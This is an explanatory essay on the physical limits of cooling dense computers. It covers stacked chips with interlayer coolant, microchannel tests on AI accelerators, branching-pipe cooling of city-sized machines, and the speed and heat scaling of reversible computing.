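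Nobody could build that 0.36-litre share as a separate computer, because it would have far too little memory for the model. A machine with only one user would also waste most of its speed. To produce a token, the chip reads each parameter it needs from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. At 4 bits per parameter, that is four operations per byte. Rubin can read 22 terabytes per second and do 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, or about 1,600 operations per byte. If it produced one token at a time for a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be busy only 0.25% of the time. With many users, the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them.

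A robot with its own onboard computer would not share it with other users. If it ran a model this way, each Rubin chip would do only about 9 × 10^13 useful operations per second. To reach 10^15, the robot would need 11 chips, which would occupy 260 litres of rack space and draw up to 36 kilowatts. At 40 percent utilisation, the same rate in the same number format would require only 1.6 litres and about 230 watts. Faster memory would narrow the gap. Stacking the memory directly on top of the processor is one way to speed it up, but the processor's heat may then have to escape through the memory.

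## Stacked chips with coolant running through them

Stacking chips brings them closer together but makes them much harder to cool. A chip thinned for stacking is about 50 microns thick, so 16 of them, each 1 centimetre square, make a block less than a millimetre high. The block gives off 16 times the heat of a single chip but has only about 15 percent more outer surface.

The lower layers also have to pass their heat through the ones above. Suppose each layer gives off q watts per square centimetre and a cooler on top removes all the heat. The boundary just below the top layer carries the heat of every other layer, the next boundary down carries one layer's heat less, and so on. If each boundary has a thermal resistance r, the bottom of a stack of n layers is hotter than the top by

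r × q × (1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1)) = r × q × n(n − 1)/2.

Most of the thermal resistance is in the film of wiring and insulation on the face of each chip. Brunschwiler, Paredes and colleagues (2009) give a typical value in *Validation of the Porous-Medium Approach to Model Interlayer-Cooled 3D-Chip Stacks* that works out at 7 kelvin for every 100 watts per square centimetre. The table below uses this value for layers that each produce 100 watts, and assumes a very good cooler, which needs a temperature difference of 10 kelvin for every 100 watts per square centimetre.

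| Layers | Heat flux into the cooler | Difference across the cooler | Difference across the stack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 watts per square centimetre | 10 kelvin | 0 | 10 kelvin |
| 4 | 400 watts per square centimetre | 40 kelvin | 42 kelvin | 82 kelvin |
| 16 | 1,600 watts per square centimetre | 160 kelvin | 840 kelvin | 1,000 kelvin |

Chips can usually run about 60 kelvin hotter than their coolant. Within that limit, and with a cooler only on the outside, one layer could give off 600 watts, a stack of four about 290 watts in total, and a stack of sixteen less than 100. Adding layers therefore reduces the total computing the stack can do, unless each operation takes less energy. Brunschwiler and colleagues conclude that this kind of cooling limits stacks to one layer of logic with memory on it, or two layers of logic whose hottest spots don't overlap.

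Even one layer of logic can overheat under memory. The Belgian research institute imec simulated a GPU with four stacks of memory directly on top of it. Imec (2025) reports that the GPU reached 140.7 degrees Celsius in AI training, and that a series of changes brought it down to 70.8. The changes included cooling the package from both sides, removing the bottom chip of each memory stack, and halving the GPU's clock rate. Halving the clock rate slowed training by 28 percent, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. Training slowed by much less than half presumably because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

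### IBM's plan for a computer packed like a brain

The alternative is to send coolant between the layers. *Toward five dimensional scaling* (2011), by Patrick Ruch, Thomas Brunschwiler, Bruno Michel and their colleagues at IBM in Zurich, makes this part of a larger plan.

They started from how little of a computer's volume does any computing. In Scientific American's *How IBM is making computers more like your brain. For real*, Michel said that processors take up a millionth of a computer's volume but 40 percent of a brain's. In 2012 he had given a figure a hundred times lower for the computer and 20 percent for the brain. The two computer figures agree if the larger counts whole chips and the smaller counts only the thin layer of circuits on their surface. A bare Rubin chip also has about a millionth of the volume of its share of a data centre. The brain figures probably differ because it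 is hard to say which parts of a neuron compute and which only communicate.

In SuperMUC, a supercomputer near Munich that IBM completed in 2012, the cooling water takes up far more space than the chips. *Ultimately Dense and Efficient Future Computers* (Michel, 2018) lists 8.08 square metres of chips and 7.9 cubic metres of cooling water. If the chips are 0.8 millimetres thick, their total volume is 6.5 litres, and the water takes up 1,200 times as much space.

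IBM wanted to free up space by using one liquid for both cooling and power, as blood does in the brain. In high-performance processors, the pins that supply power easily outnumber those that carry signals, according to Ruch, Brunschwiler and colleagues. Their replacement for the power pins was a flow battery, in which pumps push a solution of vanadium ions through fine channels. The ions react at electrodes beside the circuits to produce a current, and the liquid then carries the heat away and recharges elsewhere.

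The liquid can hold enough energy for this. Vanadium solutions typically store about 25 watt-hours per litre, or 90 joules per cubic centimetre. If the chips turned all of it into heat, the liquid would warm by about 21 kelvin, so a flow that supplied enough energy would also provide enough cooling. The electrodes limit the power. In 2012 they delivered less than 1 watt per square centimetre, which Scientific American said was 100 to 1,000 times less than processors of the time needed. Michel expected future processors to need much less power.

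### Whether density saves energy

He expected this because sending a signal means charging a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length. Transistors have shrunk for decades while chips have stayed about the same size, so the wires now waste much more energy than the transistors. In the mid-1980s, according to Ruch and colleagues, switching a transistor still took about as much energy as switching a 1-millimetre wire.

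Distance also causes delays. Under Rent's rule, the number of connections a block of circuits needs grows as a power of the number of circuits in it. Chips have too few pins to provide that many connections to the rest of the computer, so a processor may wait hundreds of clock cycles for data from main memory, using power all the while. Stacking allows thousands of connections across the whole face of a chip and makes them shorter. A million equal blocks form a square 1,000 blocks wide when laid flat, but a cube only 100 blocks wide when stacked.

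Michel estimated that moving data, including the time spent waiting for it, accounts for up to 99 percent of a computer's energy use. He thought that stacking could reduce power a hundredfold, and that a more brain-like arrangement could reduce it by another factor of 30. The hundredfold figure is very optimistic. If the remaining 1 percent stays the same, cutting the energy used to move data to a tenth reduces the total only ninefold. Eliminating that energy would reduce the total a hundredfold, so the further factor of 30 would have to come from something else, such as lower voltages.

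The group also argued from history. Michel's slides plot efficiency against density for mechanical, vacuum-tube and transistor computers, and the points fall along a line that leads to the brain, which is 10,000 times better on both measures. But smaller switches use less energy and also take up less room, so the trend doesn't show how much energy denser packing alone would save. The paper's forecast that computers would match the brain's efficiency by 2060 depends on both smaller switches and denser packing.

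IBM has built the less radical parts of the plan. Water entered Aquasar, a one-rack prototype in Zurich, at 60 degrees and left at 65, and the heat warmed a building. *Roadmap towards Ultimately-Efficient Datacenters* (2013) describes how the group scaled this up to a system of 10,000 servers. Both machines had ordinary flat chips with liquid coolers attached. A later design, the "datacenter in a box", fitted 128 small servers into two slots of a rack, with a cooling structure that also conducted their electricity. It was meant to perform 28 trillion operations per second, so a petaflop (10^15 operations per second) would have needed 36 boxes, filling nearly two racks.

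The group's best-known goal was to fit a petaflop into 10 litres, the size of a desktop PC, and Michel still presented it as a goal in 2018. A Vera Rubin rack, which takes up 23 litres per GPU, meets the goal with 16-bit numbers, at about 6 litres per petaflop, but misses it with the 64-bit numbers that supercomputer rankings use, at 700 litres per petaflop. Its designers reached this density with specialised circuits and flat processor dies under cold plates, without running coolant between layers or supplying power through liquid.

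### Channels in the back of a chip

Cooling between layers depends on very narrow channels. When water flows smoothly through a channel, heat reaches the middle of the stream only by conduction, and water conducts heat poorly. Halving the channel's width halves the distance the heat must travel, so each square centimetre of wall can transfer twice as much heat at the same temperature difference.

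Tuckerman and Pease (1981), in *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*, used this effect when others had suggested a limit of about 20 watts per square centimetre for arrays of chips. The channels can be too narrow, because at a given pressure the speed of the water is proportional to the square of the width, and slower water gets hotter before it leaves. For a chip 1 centimetre long and a pressure of about two atmospheres, Tuckerman and Pease calculated a best width of 57 microns.

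They etched channels 50 microns wide and about 300 deep into the back of a silicon wafer, with walls 50 microns thick between them. The walls carried heat into the water and increased the contact area to about six times the area of the chip. A heater on the front produced 790 watts over 1 square centimetre, and the hottest point was 71 kelvin hotter than the incoming water. The water warmed by about 22 kelvin on the way through. Pumping 8.6 cubic centimetres of it per second through the channels took 1.8 watts.

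Later designs made the idea easier to use. Electronics Cooling's *A Practical Implementation of Silicon Microchannel Coolers* (2007) describes a separate silicon cooler that was bonded to a chip and removed over 500 watts per square centimetre with 1.25 litres of water per minute. Purdue University (2017) describes channels 15 microns wide, which would normally need a very high pressure to push water through them. The researchers divided each 5,000-micron-long channel into 20 segments of 250 microns and fed each segment separately. Each segment carries a twentieth of the water over a twentieth of the distance, which reduces the pressure needed in the channels by a factor of 400. The design needs a layer of supply pipes above the channels, which takes up space.

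### Tests on AI chips

Chipmakers are now testing this kind of cooling on AI hardware. With a conventional cold plate, heat from the chip has to cross a layer of paste or similar material between the two. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) report in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that in tests by the chip manufacturer TSMC, increasing the water flow above 4 litres per minute stopped improving the cold plates' performance because this layer limited how fast heat could leave the chip.

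TSMC's alternative was to etch tiny pillars into the backs of the dies and run water between them. The test package imitated a large AI accelerator, with four processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Water at 40 degrees removed 4 kilowatts at 4 litres per minute and 5.3 kilowatts at 8 litres per minute. The better cold plate removed at most 3 kilowatts, at up to 2 litres per minute. The heaters covered roughly 14 square centimetres, so 5.3 kilowatts is about 370 watts per square centimetre, more than three times the heat flux of a Rubin GPU. At that power, the water would have warmed by less than 10 kelvin.

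This was a large improvement on TSMC's earlier results. In 2021, channels in the silicon removed 2.6 kilowatts at a temperature difference of 63 kelvin, according to The FPS Review's *TSMC Wants to Develop Chips with Built-In Water Cooling*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that a separate silicon cooler in 2025 handled just over 3 kilowatts and up to 250 watts per square centimetre, using 10 litres of water per minute.

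Microsoft has tested channels on working processors. With the Swiss company Corintis, it developed channels that branch like the veins of a leaf and direct more coolant to the hottest parts of a chip. Bolgar reports in *AI chips are getting hotter* that the system reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent and removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates. The channels had to be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon.

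In a later test, Microsoft etched straight channels into an NVIDIA GH200, an AI processor already in use. Ahmad and colleagues reported that coolant flowing at 1 litre per minute reduced the thermal resistance between the GPU and the incoming liquid by 51 to 60 percent. The chip could therefore give off at least twice as much heat at the same temperature. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations and no measurable erosion of the silicon. These results are encouraging, but a data centre with 40,000 GPUs would need very reliable channels. In 2026, TSMC was still considering the technology for future products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling* (2026).

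### Coolant between the layers

All these tests cooled the back of a single layer of processors. Brunschwiler and colleagues built a stack of three heated layers, each 1 centimetre square, with water flowing above and below every layer. Each layer added to such a stack also adds a gap for water, so heat need not build up on its way out.

The gaps were 100 microns high and had either straight channels or rows of pins. The heaters simulated the hot spots of a real processor, and the measured temperatures agreed with a computer model to within about 10 percent, after allowing for known flaws in the test device. The team then used the model to predict that a realistic stack with pins in the gaps and a pressure of 1 atmosphere could give off 390 watts, including hot spots of 250 watts per square centimetre in every layer. Most of the temperature rise came from the water warming up, because so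 little of it fits through the gaps.

Feng, Tang and colleagues at Singapore's A*STAR have since tested two stacked chips with both vertical wiring and water cooling. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips*, they report running the lower chip at 126 watts and the upper one at 136. The lower chip ran hotter because it had water on only one side, and some of that water boiled. Increasing the flow about fivefold improved heat transfer by a factor of 3 to 5 but took 100 times the pumping power.

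The table compares these two stacks with the 1981 device. Its pumping power and volume figures are calculated from the published dimensions, pressures and flow data.

| | Tuckerman and Pease | Brunschwiler and colleagues (modelled) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated layers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Watts per square centimetre of base | 790 | 390 | 262 |
| Hottest point | 94 °C | 75 °C | over 100 °C |
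| Pumping power as a share of the heat | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Coolant's share of the volume | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| Kilowatts per cubic centimetre | 20 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Pumping takes almost no power in any of them, and water takes up about a third of the space. The single layer has by far the highest power density, partly because its channels are three times as deep as the gaps in IBM's stack and the water pressure is twice as high. It also needed no space for wires to another layer.

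### Wires against water

Signals between stacked chips cross the water through vertical wires inside the pins or channel walls, so more wires leave less room for water. The wires also limit the height of the gaps, because manufacturers can't make very long, thin holes through silicon and fill them with metal. Brunschwiler and colleagues assumed a maximum wire length of 150 microns, with 100 for the water gap and 50 for the silicon layer.

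Supports shaped as pins leave 84 percent of the gap for water, while walls leave only 54 percent, so pins work better when every layer gives off heat evenly. Walls conduct more heat from layer to layer, which helps when one layer has an isolated hot spot. For larger stacks, the IBM team let water in and out on all four sides, which quadruples the flow. With pins, however, the water in the middle of the stack stands still, so designers would have to keep hot spots away from the middle.

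Smaller layers ease the conflict. Suppose water flows a distance L through a gap of height h between layers that give off q watts per square centimetre. For a given temperature rise, the flow needed for each centimetre of width is proportional to q × L. At a given pressure, the flow that the gap lets through is proportional to h³/L. The gap must therefore satisfy

h³ ∝ q × L².

If the layers are ten times shorter, the gaps can be 4.6 times lower. If the wire spacing shrinks by the same factor as the gaps, about 20 times as many wires fit into each square centimetre.

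*Benchmarking study on the thermal management landscape for 3D ICs* (2016), also from IBM, extends this approach to 50 layers. It divides 4 square centimetres of circuits into layers of 2 by 4 millimetres, each giving off 150 watts per square centimetre. The block would be 2.55 millimetres high, with room for 1,837 vertical wires per square millimetre, compared with about 100 in the 2009 stack. It would give off 600 watts, or 29 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. The longest route between two circuits, following the edges, would fall from 40 millimetres on a flat square chip to less than 9, the kind of saving Michel hoped for.

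At that density, a human-equivalent computer that gives off 1 kilowatt would fit into a cube just over 3 millimetres wide. But even heat-rejection hardware that met DARPA's goal would add about 0.9 litres, or 26,000 times the cube's volume.

A more extreme proposal, from Herrmann (2014) in *A fractal approach to the dark silicon problem*, is to abandon flat layers and build computers in the shape of a Menger sponge. This shape is made by dividing a cube into 27 smaller cubes, removing the one in the middle of each face and the one in the centre, and repeating the process on each of the 20 that remain. Circuits would cover the surfaces and coolant would fill the holes. The solid part stays connected in all directions, so wires could run through it without separate pins.

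After six rounds, the sponge fills 17 percent of the original cube and has a surface area 243 times that of one of the cube's faces. Herrmann compares it with flat slices separated by gaps as wide as the slices are thick. A cube with 122 slices has about the same surface area but is half solid, so the sponge has 1.6 times as much coolant per unit of surface. This advantage comes from the assumed thickness of the slices. The same number of slices, each a third as thick, would leave as much room for coolant as the sponge does, and in a 1-centimetre cube they would still be about 14 microns thick.

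Herrmann doesn't calculate how the coolant would flow, and the sponge's shape is poorly suited to carrying it. At a given pressure, the flow through a narrow hole rises with the fourth power of its width. Each round adds holes that are a third as wide as the last and eight times as numerous, so together they carry only about a tenth as much. The smallest holes that run straight through the sponge would get about a hundred-thousandth of the flow in the central hole, although holes of that size contain 60 percent of the surface. Herrmann took his inspiration from the lungs, but in the lungs wide passages lead into narrow ones, so air can't bypass the finest branches.

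## Machines the size of buildings and cities

The economist Robin Hanson thinks pipes that branch like the airways of the lungs could cool a city of computers. In *A Future Of Pipes* (2013), he argued that cooling would not limit the size of such a city. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by emulated human minds, or ems, which live in huge, dense blocks of hardware.

### Hanson's argument

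Hanson argues that branching pipes can cool a city by bringing cool fluid close to every point and taking the hot fluid out again, and that the pipes' share of the city's volume grows only as the logarithm of that volume. If doubling the volume once adds 1 percent of the city's space to that share, each later doubling does too. A city ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume, or about ten doublings, so its pipes fill about 10 percent more of its space, even though it has ten times as much volume for each unit of surface. The pressure that drives the fluid also grows as the logarithm of the volume.

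Larger cities also produce more per inhabitant. Economists often model a city's output as its size raised to a power slightly greater than one. Any such advantage eventually outgrows a cost that rises only logarithmically, so Hanson concludes that bigger cities can easily pay for their pipes, at least if they have large reservoirs of cool air or water nearby.

He expects pipes to fill roughly half the city, because he thinks its operators will spend as much on energy and cooling as on computers. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, he guesses that the outskirts would be cooled by air, the districts further in by water, and the centre perhaps by molten salt. Salt can absorb more heat per litre than water because it can warm by hundreds of degrees without boiling. But common heat-transfer salts freeze between 140 and 240 degrees Celsius, so the chips would have to work at temperatures that make ordinary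 chips fail.

A reader of *A Future Of Pipes* objected that cities mostly grow outwards. In a flat city the roof area grows as fast as the volume, and each block can have its own coolers, as data centres do now. The cooling problem arises only if a city gets taller as it gets wider. In *Infrastructure*, a chapter of his book, Hanson predicts that high rents will push city centres higher above ground and deeper below it, and fill them with denser hardware.

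### Where the logarithm comes from

Hanson's pipe design appears to come from Adrian Bejan, a mechanical engineer at Duke University. In *Constructal theory of organization in nature*, Bejan (2002) summarises the calculation for a T-shaped junction, where one pipe feeds two. For a fixed total volume of pipe, the flow meets least resistance if the feeding pipe is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as wide as each branch, which is Murray's law again. If the junction must also cover a fixed area, the best pipe lengths differ by the same factor.

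Each level of the tree has half as many pipes as the level it feeds, but each pipe is 1.26 times as wide and 1.26 times as long, so it holds twice as much. Every level therefore contains the same total volume of pipe. To double the city, an engineer joins two copies of it and adds a larger pipe to feed both. *beyond biology* describes the same step for blood vessels, where a doubled network needs a new, larger aorta. The existing levels still take up the same share of the city, and the new one adds an equal share. The number of levels, and so the total share taken up by pipes, grows with the logarithm of the city's volume.

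In smooth flow, the pressure drop along a pipe is proportional to flow × length ÷ width⁴. From one level to the next one up, flow increases by a factor of 2, length by 1.26 and width⁴ by 2.52. Since 2 × 1.26 ÷ 2.52 = 1, the pressure drop is the same at every level.

Under Hanson's later post *City Travel Scaling*, a commenter objected that if the pipes' share of the city keeps growing, however slowly, they must eventually fill it. Hanson answered that pressure can change as well as pipe volume, which is a good answer for this design. If the pipes are limited to a fixed share of the city, divided among n levels, they get narrower as n rises, and the total pressure grows as n³. Going from 20 levels to 40 makes the city a million times larger but needs only eight times the pressure.

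Large animals are only weak evidence against Hanson's view of what pipes can do, because researchers dispute both how animals' metabolic rate scales with mass and why. The physicist Geoffrey West argues that the rate rises only as the 3/4 power of mass because of the way blood vessels branch. Hanson replies that, if so, evolution never found the better designs. Bejan derives the same 3/4 power from the heat that animals lose through paired arteries and veins, and cites a review of the data that found little evidence against a 2/3 power.

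### What happens when the flow turns turbulent

*Optimality to Flow and Design of Branching Ducts* (Pepe, Rocha and Miguel, 2018) states that the 1.26 rule requires impermeable walls and a flow that is steady, fully developed and laminar, meaning the fluid moves in smooth layers. The formulas also leave out the junctions. When Pepe and colleagues simulated water flowing through a T, the junction accounted for a quarter of the total resistance, but the best proportions still matched the formulas.

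A city-sized computer would not meet the condition of laminar flow. Water moving at 1 metre per second becomes turbulent in any pipe wider than about 2 millimetres, so nearly all the pipes in a large building would carry turbulent flow.

Hanson writes that the logarithmic rule also covers turbulent flow, and Bejan's method does give such a design. In it, pipe widths change by a factor of 2^(3/7) at each junction and lengths by a factor of 2^(1/7), so every level again has equal volume and equal pressure. But each time the city's volume doubles, the largest pipes get only 10 percent longer while a cube-shaped city gets 26 percent wider, so the pipes would soon be too short to reach across it.

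If the pipes are long enough, each new level takes up a share of the city about 14 percent larger than the level below and needs about 14 percent more pressure. In a city ten times as wide, the largest pipes take up 3.7 times the share. That is much less than a tenfold increase, but the share now grows as a power of the city's size instead of logarithmically, which weakens the economic argument. If doubling a city raises output per person by 10 percent, the space and pressure the pipes need, which grow by 14 percent, will eventually outweigh the gain, though how soon depends on how small they are to begin with.

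### How fast the water has to move

A simpler calculation shows where the limit lies without assuming any particular layout. Take a cube of side L that gives off q watts per cubic metre, so its total heat is qL³. Coolant enters through a share f of one face at speed v and leaves through the opposite face. It absorbs c joules per cubic metre for each kelvin it warms, so it carries off f × L² × v × c × ΔT. Setting the two equal gives

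v = qL / (f c ΔT).

The speed rises in proportion to the width of the machine, and no arrangement of pipes inside can change that. (In Bejan's laminar tree, too, the fluid moves 1.26 times as fast at each level up, which keeps pace with the width.)

Faster water needs more pressure. *Constructal theory of pattern formation* (Bejan, 2007) gives the pressure drop per metre of straight pipe as 2 × friction factor × density × speed² ÷ width. The friction factor is about 0.004 for turbulent water in fairly smooth pipes. Pumping power is pressure times flow, so its ratio to the heat removed is the pressure divided by c × ΔT. For water that warms by 50 kelvin, c × ΔT is about 2,100 atmospheres, so supplying each atmosphere of pressure takes only 0.05 percent of the machine's power.

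The table assumes 1 kilowatt of heat per litre, water that warms by 50 kelvin, and straight pipes that take up half the cube. Each pipe is a thousandth as wide as the cube.

| Width of cube | Heat | Water speed | Pressure | Pumping power as a share of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 1 gigawatt | 0.1 metres per second | negligible | negligible |
| 100 metres | 1 terawatt | 1 metre per second | 0.07 atmospheres | 0.003% |
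| 1 kilometre | 1,000 terawatts | 10 metres per second | 7 atmospheres | 0.3% |
| 10 kilometres | 1 million terawatts | 95 metres per second | 700 atmospheres | 35% |

Pumping water through the machine takes little power up to a width of 1 kilometre, but a prohibitive amount at 10 kilometres. Doubling either the width or the power density doubles the speed the water needs and quadruples the pressure. At 100 kilowatts per litre, a cube 10 metres wide needs water at 10 metres per second, and one 100 metres wide needs 700 atmospheres of pressure. At the 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre that Drexler thought he could remove, water would reach 10 metres per second in a cube only 1 centimetre wide. Air is useless at these sizes because, even at 1 kilowatt per litre, it would have to blow through the 10-metre cube at about the speed of sound.

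The machine's surface area therefore limits how much heat it can shed. If water can flow no faster than 10 metres per second, the limit is about a gigawatt per square metre of the face, however the pipes branch.

But today's computers are far from that limit. A solid block of hardware with the power density of a Vera Rubin rack, 137 watts per litre, could be more than 7 kilometres wide before its cooling water had to move at 10 metres per second. A complete data centre, including its aisles and coolers, gives off less than 4 watts per litre.

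Hanson's condition about reservoirs matters more than the pipes, because energy supply and the surroundings would limit such a city much sooner. The kilometre-wide cube in the table would use about 50 times as much energy as the whole world now does. Its cooling water would flow at 4.8 million cubic metres per second, more than 20 times the flow of the Amazon, so only an ocean could supply it. Spread over the Earth's surface, its heat would come to 2 watts per square metre, comparable to the warming effect of human activity so far.

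### DeBenedictis's best possible supercomputer (2004)

In *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game* (2004), Erik DeBenedictis, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, asked how fast a supercomputer could ever become using ordinary, irreversible logic. The paper considers machines that simulate physical events such as crashes and explosions. Each processor updates its own small region of the simulated space, then all the processors share a result before the next step begins.

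His model quantifies the trade-off Sandberg described between fast signals and easy cooling. A signal needs at least 2√3 × L ÷ (speed of light) to cross a cube with sides of length L from corner to corner and return, so the best machine is as small as its cooling allows. If a design gives off too much heat, the model "inflates" it by moving all its parts evenly apart until the surface is big enough to shed the heat.

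DeBenedictis cooled his cube through all six faces, ideally with branching pipes in a pyramid behind each face. He calculated the heat that various coolants could carry through each square centimetre:

| Coolant | Speed | Heat removed per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Air, warming by 15 kelvin | 3 metres per second | 4.5 watts |
| Water, warming by 15 kelvin | 1 metre per second | 6,270 watts |
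| Boiling water | 3 metres per second, as steam | 1,500 watts |

Boiling water performs worse than liquid water in this model because the escaping steam takes up so much of the surface. The model multiplies these figures by the area of all six faces, which seems too high by a factor of two for air and liquid water, since half the surface has to let the coolant out. The study's tables also list 100,000 watts per square centimetre for Drexler's pipes, ten times the figure in *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, while the study's text says the pipes could remove 10 kilowatts from a one-centimetre cube.

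DeBenedictis calculated the energy per operation from the error rate a supercomputer can tolerate. To run for years without a mistake, it can make at most one error in 10^30 to 10^40 logic operations, and thermal noise keeps errors that rare only if each signal carries about 100 kT of energy. He estimated that a 64-bit arithmetic operation switches 20,000 gates, which brings the total to 2 million kT, or about 8 femtojoules at room temperature. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU uses about 6,600 times as much for a 64-bit operation, though its designers gave priority to low-precision arithmetic.

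He concluded that the simulations then planned could reach between 10^18 and 10^21 operations per second, depending on the problem. At his minimum energy, 10^21 operations per second would release 8.3 megawatts from the arithmetic alone, without memory or communication. If half the surface lets coolant in, the cube would need to be about 8 metres wide with his air cooling but only 21 centimetres wide with his water cooling. In the earlier table, which assumed 1 picojoule per operation and 1 kilowatt per litre, the same speed required 1,000 cubic metres.

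His results for larger problems imply that cooling does not get harder with size, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine and slow it down. A simulation with a thousand times as many cells needs a thousand times the volume, so the machine is ten times as wide and each step takes ten times as long. The machine does a thousand times the work per step in ten times the time, so its power rises a hundredfold, as does its surface area.

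Standard theory predicts a much faster machine because processors can combine their results in a branching tree, where the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the number of processors. DeBenedictis points out that this prediction leaves out the length of the branches, and that a large enough machine built on this principle would break the laws of physics. The turbulent version of the pipe tree has a similar flaw.

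Signal delays would do less to limit heat in Hanson's city. A computer a kilometre wide whose parts had to stay in step could complete at most about 87,000 steps per second. But separate minds in separate buildings can each run at full speed without waiting for one another, so the city's heat would grow with its volume.

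## Reversible computers, which give off less heat when run slowly

DeBenedictis's limits apply to ordinary logic, where each operation uses at least a fixed amount of energy however slowly the machine runs. A reversible computer can give off less heat per operation by running more slowly. It keeps the information that ordinary gates discard and moves electric charge gradually enough to recover much of the energy.

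### Undoing an AND gate

Michael Frank, a computer engineer who has worked on reversible computers since the 1990s, gives an example in *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* with three devices, A, B and C, that hold one bit each. A circuit computes A AND C and stores the result in B. When the program no longer needs that result, an ordinary computer overwrites it, and erasing the old bit gives off heat. But if A and C are still available, they determine what B contains, so a reversible circuit can use them to undo the calculation and return B to zero without erasing anything.

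The Toffoli gate loses no information, because each of the eight possible inputs to its three bits, A, B and C, leads to a different output. It leaves A and C unchanged and flips B if both of them are 1. If B starts at 0, it becomes A AND C, and applying the gate again returns B to 0. An AND gate that keeps only its output loses 1.19 bits on average if all its inputs are equally likely, and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

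### Bennett's method and its cost

Earley recounts that Landauer thought reversible computing was impractical because memory would fill up with old intermediate results. In 1973 Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed how to clear them. The computer runs the program forward while recording every step, copies the answer, and then runs the program backward, which removes the record. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every sign of having been there. Freitas cites the physicist Richard Feynman's conclusion that the whole calculation might then need only about kT of energy for each bit of the answer, however many steps it takes.

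A reversible computer can record each step of a calculation, then run the calculation backwards to clear the record. This doubles the number of steps, and the memory needed for the record grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. A processor that carries out 100 million instructions per second would add six billion entries in a minute. This memory takes up space, so each unit of volume does less computing (Frank and Knight, 1997, *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*).

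In 1989 Bennett described a method that needs much less memory. The computer runs the first half of the program, saves its state at the midpoint and clears the record. It runs the second half from there, then goes through the first half again to remove the saved midpoint. It can split each half in the same way, repeatedly. Doubling the program's length then triples the work but adds only one saved state, so a program of t steps takes a time proportional to t^1.58. Frank and Knight calculate that a one-minute program would take about a year.

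Programs designed to be reversible from the start can avoid most of this overhead. Frank and Knight's group wrote one that simulates the quantum behaviour of an electron. It ran at a steady speed on a simulated reversible processor without accumulating leftover data. Simulations of reversible physics suit the method unusually well, and Frank and Knight did not know how many other problems have equally efficient reversible programs.

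### Why slow switching wastes less energy

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also recover their charge. An ordinary gate with capacitance C and voltage V wastes ½CV² of energy when it charges and another ½CV² when it discharges to ground.

In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, so the gate's voltage can keep up with it. The current is then CV/t. Flowing through a resistance R for the time t, it produces heat equal to

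(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t.

Switching half as fast halves the heat. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back and the supply can reuse its energy. But the supply must start at the gate's voltage, or current will rush between them and waste energy. Something else in the circuit must therefore still indicate whether the gate holds a 0 or a 1, so the logic has to be reversible too.

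Frank and Knight describe a good chip of 1997 as having a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 60 femtofarads (6 × 10^-14 farads) and a supply of 1 volt. Charging a gate abruptly wastes 3 × 10^-14 joules, while charging it over 60 nanoseconds wastes 6 × 10^-16 joules, fifty times less. The signal is just as strong, so noise is no more likely to corrupt it. In MIRI's *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, Frank explains that a reliable bit needs tens of kT of energy, but a reversible device doesn't have to lose that energy at every step.

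A gate at half speed also does half as many operations, so its power falls to a quarter. Earley told FirstPrinciples that this suits AI because many chips can share the work, and two chips at half speed can do as much as one at full speed while using half the power. Earley has a commercial interest in the idea as co-founder and chief technology officer of Vaire, which develops reversible chips. Frank also works there.

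### How the speed of a reversible machine grows with its size

If a machine can shed at most φ watts per unit of surface area A, and every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, its speed can grow only in proportion to A.

In a reversible machine, an operation releases b × f joules, where f is the number of operations each device does per second and b depends on the technology. Each device then gives off b × f² watts. With ρ devices in each unit of volume, a machine of volume V gives off ρVbf² watts, which cannot exceed φA. The highest possible f is √(φA/ρbV), and the speed of the whole machine is

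ρV × f = √(φρ/b) × √(AV).

Increasing the radius a hundredfold gives the machine 10^4 times the surface and 10^6 times the volume.

| Kind of machine | Active devices | Speed of each | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 10^4 times as many | unchanged | 10^4 times |
| Reversible | 10^6 times as many | one tenth | 10^5 times |
| No heat limit | 10^6 times as many | unchanged | 10^6 times |

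An irreversible machine needs a thousand times the volume to perform a hundred times as many operations per second, while a reversible one needs only about 250 times the volume.

Frank and Knight derived this law by assuming that heat per operation is proportional to speed. Earley later proved that no design can do better, under fairly broad assumptions. These are that the machine occupies a convex region, runs continuously above absolute zero and has parts of limited density, and that only limited power can pass through each unit of surface. Earley counts elementary steps, whether useful or not, and leaves the overhead of synchronising the parts to a later paper.

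A frictionless computer would escape the limit. One proposal used billiard balls that compute by bouncing off one another. Bennett calculated that even with perfect balls, tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. Earley suggests using molecules that react in both directions, but slightly more often forward than backward. If 50.5 percent of the reactions go forward, the computer makes progress at 1 percent of the rate at which its molecules react. Each net step then releases about 0.02 kT of heat, or about 1/35 of the Landauer limit.

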